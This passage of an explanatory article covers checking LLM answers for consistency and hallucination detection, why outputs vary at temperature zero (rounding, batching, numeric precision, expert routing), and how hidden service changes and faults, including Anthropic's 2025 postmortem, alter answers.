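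Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After one pass through the training data, it made 1,630 with standard DPO and 1,591 with the cap, only 2.4% fewer. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap, 35.3% fewer. The cap therefore mostly prevented damage from repeated passes and removed few of the errors already there. It also made errors easier to detect, with agreement among samples reaching an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.51 under standard DPO.

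### Changing the wording of the question

These checks all repeat the same prompt. Ganesh and colleagues instead vary the prompt, and they call it "prompt multiplicity" when different versions produce different answers but similar overall accuracy. They count answers to a question as stable if two randomly chosen versions agree at least 80% of the time. They also measure ambiguity, the share of benchmark questions for which at least two versions lead to different answers.

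One study tested 16 models on eight benchmarks. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, shuffling the answer options barely affected accuracy (the standard deviation was about half a percentage point). Yet five of the six models in the study's main results changed their answer on at least half of the questions. Accuracy stayed nearly the same because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

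Models with similar accuracy also differed widely in consistency. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both answered about 35% of the Med-HALT questions correctly, but Llama2 changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions and Llama3 on 31.0%. These figures can make models look more erratic than they are, because a question counts as ambiguous if even one version leads to a different answer. If 19 of 20 versions lead to the same answer, two randomly chosen versions still agree about 90% of the time.

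One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Its post-trained version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of the correct answer, amoxicillin. A doctor who reordered the options would therefore notice the first model's inconsistency but not the second model's repeated error.

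On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, most errors were persistent. This makes sense if the models learned the misconceptions from their training data. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection scores, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA. They conclude that the methods detect consistency, not correctness. This conclusion fits the TruthfulQA results well but is a little too strong overall, since consistent answers were often also correct on the other benchmarks.

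Looking up information can also make answers less consistent. In tests, giving the models passages from Wikipedia made more answers consistently right, but it also turned many persistent errors into unstable ones. The search system matched words, so different phrasings of a question retrieved different passages. This instability is a problem for anyone who wants repeatable answers, but it makes some errors easier to detect.

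The newest models in the study are from 2024, and all the tests are multiple-choice. The software scored the probability of each option rather than answers the models wrote. The percentages may therefore be quite different for current assistants. The distinction between stable and unstable errors applies to free-form answers too, but grouping those answers by meaning requires judgements that could introduce errors.

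### Combining samples with token probabilities

Alansari and Luqman recommend combining detection methods, because confidence-based checks miss confident errors and agreement-based checks are poor at detecting subtle factual ones. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven question sets with one Llama model and three OpenAI GPT models, the newest being GPT-5.4. They sampled ten answers to most questions and used both the answers' meanings and the token probabilities.

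Some questions that led to hallucinations had answers that all formed a single meaning group, which makes semantic entropy zero. Their share ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. The answers within a group may still have varied, because Pawar and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and two sums of money that differ in one digit can have very similar embeddings. The test of mutual implication used by Farquhar and colleagues should separate them.

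The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the grouping did discard useful information. The table gives AUROCs for standard semantic entropy and two alternatives. The graded version skips the grouping and calculates entropy from how similar the answers are. TopK uses token probabilities, and for this model it measures only how much the tokens' average log-probability varied between answers.

| Questions | Standard semantic entropy | Graded version | TopK |
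|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

On the financial summaries and the cheques, standard semantic entropy did no better than chance, while the graded version scored 0.75 or more on the same answers. The answers must therefore have differed in ways that the standard version's grouping missed. On the finance and reading questions, neither version helped much, but TopK did.

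Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on both types of information, using answers already labelled as right or wrong. Their "stacked" classifiers had the best or joint-best result in 11 of 26 comparisons and were within 0.05 of the best in 20. A combination is therefore a sensible default for anyone who has labelled examples from the same kind of task. The evidence for any particular ranking is weak, because each set has only 30 to 200 questions and the leading method's confidence interval always overlapped with at least one other method's.

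Both approaches missed some errors. Among the hallucinated questions with a single meaning group, TopK gave 21% to 56%, depending on the question set, a lower uncertainty score than a typical question without a hallucination. No threshold could catch these errors without also flagging more than half of the good answers.

### Agreement between different models

When one model answers the same question repeatedly, each answer is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. More samples give a better estimate of the model's most probable answer, but no new information about whether that answer is true. Agreement from a different model could be better evidence because its probabilities are different. How much better depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

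Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and each question has two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 9%, so an answer they agree on is right about 84% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 20% of the questions, and each is wrong on another 10% that the other gets right, they agree on the right answer 60% of the time and on the wrong one 20% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right 75% of the time, barely better than the 70% from one model alone.

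When a question has many possible answers, independent guesses will rarely match. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers, so comparing them would have exposed the problem. Models are more likely to share an error when their training data favour a particular wrong answer. Hu and colleagues found that many models recommended walking to a car wash, and models trained on similar web text could easily learn the same misconceptions. None of these studies measures how often separately queried models give the same false answer, so there is no good basis for treating agreement between models as independent confirmation.

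Agreement is even weaker evidence if the models have read each other's answers. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) studied six AI agents that answered 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA over five rounds. After the first round, each agent received answers from others in the group before answering again. A false claim by one agent could therefore reach several others, whose agreement would look like additional support.

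Jamshidi describes this spread with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for infections. A value above 1 means that false claims tend to keep spreading. The number was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in networks where a few agents had many connections. A defence that reduced the influence of unreliable agents and checked claims against outside sources lowered the overall number to 0.81 and the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. The agents' answers also became more consistent with each other, but the improvement in accuracy can't be credited to agreement alone because the defence included outside checks.

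## Why can identical inputs give different outputs at temperature zero?

Language models often give different answers to the same input at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The company sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

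The variation starts with rounding errors, which depend on how the server groups its work. Occasionally a rounding error changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A decimal version with three digits would store the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250, although the exact answer is 1,253.4. Any addition can lose digits in this way, so the total may depend on which numbers the computer adds first. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

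(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 1e20, so it disappears. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. The company also took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero and summed them in 10,000 random orders. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Rounding errors are much larger in language models, which usually run in less precise formats. A common one, bf16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.008, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives about 1.008. If it adds 1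 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again.

The steps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Near 20, a realistic size for a logit, bf16 can represent 19.875, 20 and 20.125 but nothing in between.

### How other people's requests change the order

Most of a model's computation consists of long sums. Multiplying two matrices, for example, means adding up thousands of products for each number in the result. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, use routines called kernels to divide this work among many cores.

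The fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch size. Suppose each request needs a sum of 100 numbers. With 500 requests, a kernel can give several whole sums to each core, which adds the numbers in each sum from first to last. With one request, that method would leave all but one core idle, so the kernel may split the 100 numbers into five groups of 20, add up the groups at the same time and then combine the five subtotals. Both methods are sound, but they add the numbers in different orders, so they can round differently.

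Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once alone and once with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row should be identical, since the other rows aren't used to calculate it. The largest difference between them was 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Repeating the comparison on the same hardware and software would give the same difference.

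A server processes more requests together when it is busy, so its batch size varies with traffic. This makes a request's result depend on other people's requests. The server is deterministic in a narrow sense, because the same requests in the same batches would always produce the same results. But each user controls only their own request and cannot see the others.

The size of a batch can change a request's result, but the content of the other requests in the batch normally has no direct effect. This is because most kernels treat all inputs of the same shape in the same way, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42*.

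Besides batch size, the order can depend on whether a server reuses earlier results and which kernels it runs. To save time, many servers store their intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as a long set of instructions, and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse with requests sent one at a time, so the batch size was always one. Outputs still differed, because the reuse changed how many of a request's tokens the model processed in one pass. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the kernels for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

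### The older explanation

Programmers knew about rounding long before 2025, but they usually blamed the GPU itself for differing outputs. In *A question on determinism*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one commenter describes floating-point calculations on GPUs as inherently nondeterministic and says tiny differences can change the choice between two likely tokens. A more detailed version of this explanation is that a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. If each thread added its result to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would vary from run to run.

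Some GPU operations do process numbers in an order that can vary between runs. But Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model normally uses none of them to calculate its next token, because kernel designers have found equally fast methods with a fixed order. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, using many parallel threads and low-precision numbers, and the results were identical to the last bit.

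Other evidence also points to batching as the cause. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through a model twice on its own before running it in a batch. The two solo runs matched on every token in every valid experiment, which is hard to explain if the random order in which threads finish affects the result. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which are slower, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

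The batch explanation has since become standard among developers of server software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of nondeterminism, but it repeats the earlier article's conclusion without testing it independently. The older explanation was right about rounding and close choices between tokens, but wrong that parallel hardware makes the variation unavoidable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the same type of operation gave bit-identical results at different batch sizes on Apple's graphics software, so the dependence on batch size is a design choice.

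### How a tiny change in a logit changes the token

A rounding error can change a greedy choice only if the two highest logits are very close. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model had to continue a sentence with "know" or "have". In one run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, the two had 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have". The first pair of probabilities implies a gap between the logits of

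ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125

This is one bf16 step for numbers between 16 and 32. A change in the last digit that bf16 can store was therefore enough to turn a lead of almost six percentage points in the first run into a near tie in the second.

Such close choices are uncommon. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked 32,640 token choices by a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, comparing batch sizes of 1 and 32 in fp16, a 16-bit format that is more precise than bf16. Only 62 choices (0.19%) changed, and in all of them the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05. The gap was larger in 31,235 of the choices checked.

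In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often tokens changed between two runs for five larger models in bf16 on maths and programming problems. At positions where the preceding text was still the same in both runs, 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens changed. For the four Llama and Qwen models, the token from the other run was always among the model's top three. For the fifth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of the changes involved a token outside the top 50, which a swap between near-ties can't explain.

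In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied token probabilities, which can shift even when the chosen token stays the same. They ran four models on four types of chip, putting each test question in a batch with other questions and repeating this 50 times. They stopped comparing at the first token where any two runs differed, so that every probability was based on the same preceding text.

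Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern must come from the softmax. With only two possible tokens, the softmax formula at T = 1 reduces to

p = 1/(1 + exp(−g))

where g is the first token's logit minus the second's. Adding 0.125 to g raises a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but it raises 80% only to 81.9% and 99% only to 99.1%.

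In greedy decoding, a token with a mid-range probability can still be too far ahead of its rivals for rounding to change the choice. A token with a probability of 80% leads its nearest rival by at least ln(80/20), or about 1.4. In a bf16 test on maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a median gap of 0.125 where tokens changed, and a maximum of 0.875. The whole middle range matters when developers use sampling with a fixed seed to reproduce the output. If rounding moves the dividing line between two tokens by three percentage points, the same random number will select a different token about 3% of the time.

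Findings differ on which batch sizes cause the most variation. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batch sizes from 2 to 64. Their results for 16, 32 and 64 were identical, presumably because the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three.

In the same tests, the problem disappeared at some combinations of text length and batch size. With texts of 384 tokens, the gap between the top two logits changed at about 54% of positions for batch sizes of 8 and 16, but at none for a batch size of 32. With texts of 512 tokens, the gap didn't change at any of the three batch sizes. A developer who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic. These results apply to one model on one type of GPU, so they don't show which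 settings are safe for other models or GPUs.

### How one token changes the rest of the text

Even a low rate of changes affects many answers, because a single different token is enough to make two texts differ. If each token had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, the share of 1,000-token answers that matched would be

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

For answers of 10,000 tokens, which reasoning models can easily produce, it would be less than 1 in 20,000.

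This formula fits at least one experiment well. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave maths problems to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 0.65% of its tokens changed between batch sizes of 1 and 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, so the formula predicts that about 54% of the answers would differ, and 53.8% did.

In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with his date of birth and the word "in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, producing 80 versions in total.

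Gond and colleagues measured how quickly answers diverge after the first difference. They sent 350 real user prompts to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again at six per second, so that the server processed them in changing batches. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. Most pairs that differed once did so again almost immediately.

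Rounding errors don't seem to build up as the text gets longer, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as accumulating. Chu and colleagues compared the intermediate results that models store for each token in batched and reference runs. The difference stayed low and steady until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of between 12 and 82 in the models' final layers. Long answers are therefore more likely to diverge mainly because they contain more close choices between tokens.

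### How much numerical precision matters

More precise number formats have smaller steps between values, so rounding changes fewer tokens. The table shows Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's results for Qwen2.5-0.5B by format, comparing batch sizes of 1 and 32 on a newer GPU than in the fp16 test above. The third column follows from the definitions of the formats.

| Format | Bits for the fraction | Step near 20 | Typical change in the gap between the top two logits | Tokens changed, out of 32,640 |
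|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 320 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 45 |
| fp32 | 23 | 0.000002 | 0.00001 | 0 |

Each extra bit halves the step, so the three additional bits in fp16 make its steps one-eighth the size of those in bf16. The smallest measured changes differed by exactly this factor. About half of the gaps did not change in the two 16-bit formats because the errors were too small to affect the rounded values.

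Yuan and colleagues tested whether these small errors affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering. In bf16, more than 90% of its answers to MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, differed somewhere between setups, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

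The same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups in bf16 and zero in fp32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so nine points is about three problems. On MATH500, the standard deviation in bf16 was only 1.04 points. The scores of ordinary models, which gave much shorter answers, varied less on AIME'24, with standard deviations of 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.92 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

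The experiment supports fp32 more clearly than fp16. A second reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had a standard deviation on AIME'24 of 4.60 points in bf16 and 6.00 in fp16. Scores should vary less in fp16, but the test has so few problems that chance could easily reverse the order. The setups also used different hardware, so a user who repeats a prompt on one unchanged service should see less variation than these figures suggest. But two researchers who test the same model with the same prompts and settings on different machines may get different scores, so a difference of a few points on a short test is poor evidence that one model is better than another.

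### Do mixture-of-experts models vary more?

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, use a mixture of experts, which means they contain many subnetworks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates only the few with the highest scores. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token.

In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens at a time. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) note in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that tokens from different requests then compete for places. If another user's tokens fill an expert, yours may go to another expert or to none. The output then depends on the content of the whole batch, which affects it more directly than rounding does. This observation was the basis for an early claim that GPT-4 varied at temperature zero because it was a mixture-of-experts model.

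The claim does not explain the variation in general. Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models are dense, so they have no experts to route tokens to, yet their outputs still vary. Qwen3-235B does use experts, but Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from it by changing only the kernels, to fix the order of addition. That change would not have removed variation caused by tokens competing for places in changing batches. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't check whether the claim was true of that model.

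A mixture of experts can also magnify rounding errors. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny change can make the router activate a different one, and the next layer then receives a noticeably different input. A dense model has no router, so a tiny change in one layer normally causes only a small change in the next.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, 2025). They generated solutions to 2,048 maths problems with one program, then processed the same text with another that developers use for training. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

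The researchers compared the two programs' token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. When they made the second program reuse the first one's routing decisions, the mixture-of-experts model's divergence fell to 0.00075. Different routing therefore caused most of its extra discrepancy relative to the dense model.

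However, two separate programs probably differ more than two runs of the same server, so the 94% figure doesn't estimate what users experience. To find out whether mixture-of-experts models vary more under changing batches, researchers would have to compare them with otherwise closely matched dense models. As Verma points out, without such a comparison they can't attribute a difference between two models to one part of their design.

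### What the noise does to accuracy

Rounding doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it can change a wrong answer into a right one as easily as the reverse. Suppose a well-calibrated model must choose between two possible answers with a logit gap of 0.125. The leading answer is right 53% of the time and the other 47%. The model is already close to guessing, so if rounding makes it choose the second answer, its chance of being right falls by only six percentage points.

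Rounding also doesn't change most confident errors. In the invented Nobel example, "Haruki" had a logit of 2 and "Jon" had 1. A gap of 1 is larger than any at which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw a token change, so the model would very probably keep naming Murakami however busy the server was. If the gap were only 0.05, the model might name Murakami at one moment and Fosse at the next. But if those were the only two candidates, their probabilities would be about 51% and 49%, and the changing batch would only reveal that uncertainty, which comes from the model's training.

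Many changes don't affect whether an answer is true. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were correct, because Queens is part of New York City. But a harmless change of wording can still matter later, especially in a long chain of reasoning. A model that writes "have" instead of "know" may then try a different method and reach a different result, even if it seems sure of its final answer in both cases. Sampling could also have produced either line of reasoning.

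A model's average score can hide changes in individual answers because the gains and losses largely cancel. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examines this in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time. Changing the number format or the type of GPU barely affected average accuracy, but some individual outcomes changed. Disagreement between setups ranged from 0.005 to 0.025 for question answering and from 0.03 to 0.10 for programming, where zero means that each question always had the same outcome. Models that write one token at a time may have different rates, but their AIME'24 and MATH500 results fit the same pattern, since scores varied less on MATH500, the larger test.

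A factual answer that changes at temperature zero is therefore worth checking, because the model gave nearly equal probability to at least two continuations. Repeated sampling is a better test of uncertainty, since rounding noise changes the output only when the top choices are nearly tied.

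## What else can change between two identical requests?

Rounding can change an answer even when the model, the input and the settings all stay the same. On a commercial service they often don't, and the user may have no way to tell. Two requests can be identical at several levels:

| What is identical | What may still differ |
|---|---|
| The words the user typed | Hidden instructions, the date, saved notes, search results and other text that the service adds |
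| Everything the model receives as input | The version of the model, the decoding settings and the amount of reasoning |
| The input, the model version and the settings | The type of chip, the server software, the other requests in the batch, and any faults |

Strictly speaking, only differences in the bottom row cause nondeterminism. Most users see only their own words and the answer, so they can't tell which row a difference came from.

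### Text that the user does not see

Besides inserting the date, a company can edit the rest of its system prompt at any time. On three occasions in 2025, the Grok chatbot on the social network X answered users under a modified system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Anyone who repeated an old question at those times unknowingly sent the model a different input.

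Web search adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. Those pages may differ from one day to the next, and they can depend on where the user is. OpenAI's reference page for developers, *Create chat completion*, lists the user's location as an option for web search. Other tools, such as one that looks up a bank balance or a share price, can also return new results. When an answer changes because the facts have changed, both versions may be correct.

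Some chatbots also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A less obvious kind of memory is the model's earlier reasoning, which developers send back with each new message. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that this reasoning works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If a developer replays a stored conversation from another account, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning before the model receives the text, and the request still succeeds. An engineer who uses a separate test account to investigate a customer's bad answer may therefore give the model less information than it had the first time.

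### The same request, a different model or setting

Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for commercial products.

A name that refers to one model is safer, but the software around that model can still change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault in how its software encoded images for them. The names stayed the same, but the models understood images better, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

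Software between the user and the model can also alter a request. Agno, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, found that its code treated a temperature of zero as if the developer had set none. As Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) explains, Claude then ran at its default temperature, which is close to 1, so developers who thought they had turned off random sampling were still using plenty of it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignored one of its reasoning-effort settings for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026. Once it began applying the setting, an unchanged request could produce a different amount of reasoning.

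The amount of reasoning also varies by design. Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much to reason, and developers can only adjust the depth, using an effort setting. The default effort is high on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 but medium on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A developer who has never set the effort may therefore change it just by changing the model's name. Anthropic warns that such a request still succeeds and that the difference shows up only in cost, speed and results.

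A different model may also answer. If Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request, Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 replies instead, provided the developer has enabled this option.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. In a reply that the programmer Simon Willison published on his website, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that the model file had never changed and that every server ran exactly the same software, so he saw no way for drift to happen. Clinton's point about the file was reasonable, but an answer also depends on the software that selects a server, runs the file and picks the tokens. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced three faults into that software.

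Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes them in unusual detail. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The first fault was in routing. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could accept a million tokens of input. From 5 August, its routing software sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave them worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

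The routing was also "sticky": a server that handled one message was likely to handle the follow-ups, so some users got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing. The rate of misrouting varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and affecting fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might include Thai or Chinese characters, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

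The third involved a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to the more precise fp32 to save time. Different parts of the program could then rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token could disappear from the list of candidates. Anthropic added a workaround.

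In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. The software used a fast, approximate version of top-k to find the most probable tokens. This version was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

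A fault like this can produce a false answer that doesn't come from what the model learned. Suppose a model gives "Jon" a probability of 67% and "Haruki" 24% in the Nobel example. If the software drops "Jon", greedy decoding picks "Haruki", and the answer is wrong even though the model gave the right name a higher probability.

The fault was hard to catch because it came and went with unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution. They also switched to an exact top-k and moved some additional operations to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

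### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic's usual tests missed the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a stray Thai word in the middle of a solution may not change the final answer, and many benchmarks check only that answer.

The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model normally gets 80% of them right. Chance alone gives the score a standard error of

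√(0.8 × 0.2/1000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If misrouting affected 0.8% of requests and halved their accuracy, the score would fall by only 0.3 points. Each run would need about 125,000 independent questions for that drop to be twice the standard error of the difference between two runs. If misrouting affected 16% of requests, the score would fall by 6.4 points. A test of 1,000 questions should detect that, but only if the test requests passed through the same faulty routing at the same time. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

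User reports were also confusing because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random deterioration. The earliest complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, since a language model gives some bad answers even when everything works. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made examples harder to find. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its traffic, because such changes are routine.

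### How outsiders can detect a changed model

In their December 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial models by sending each one the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. They recorded the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens, and ignored which token came back. Log probabilities are much more sensitive to changes than the text is. If the top token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, it is still the most likely token, but its log probability moves from −0.51 to −0.60.

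The log probabilities are noisy too. Over two weeks in August 2025, the values that GPT-4.1 returned for the same letter kept fluctuating, with each token's value staying around its own average. A difference between two single readings therefore tells us very little. The method instead compares averages, since noise scatters the readings around an average while a changed model tends to move the average itself. It takes a set of readings from each of two periods and calculates

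S = (1/n) × sum_i |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of different tokens, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods.

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than noise would explain. Suppose there are ten readings from Monday and ten from Tuesday, and S is 0.2. The test mixes all 20 readings, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.2 or more, noise is an unlikely explanation, and the model or the system that runs it has probably changed.

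Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, made, for example, by training them a little further or removing some parameters. They mixed the test prompts with other requests to create realistic noise. The method distinguished altered models from originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method based on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one based on the wording of longer answers. Hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with the new method, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two.

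The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. Nobody outside the companies knew when real changes had occurred, so the researchers used a stricter rule than the permutation test. They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

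The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but such a strict rule could easily miss small changes. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

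The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. In one flagged case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. A one-letter prompt could also miss a fault that affects only long inputs. The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. OpenAI no longer offers them for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot monitor that model this way.

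### What users can control

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023 with a guide called *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*. Each response came with a "system fingerprint", a code for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. OpenAI (2023) expected to change its configuration a few times a year, and told developers that outputs would "mostly be identical" when the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched.

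Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, written for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, gave less assurance. It described some variation as "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and said that longer responses are generally less repeatable. This is what we would expect if batching causes much of the variation, because a fingerprint identifies the configuration but not the other requests in the batch.

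OpenAI has since archived its guide. Its API reference still describes the seed as "best effort", with no guarantee. A developer on OpenAI's forum reports finding no seed setting in the newer Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for new projects (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*).

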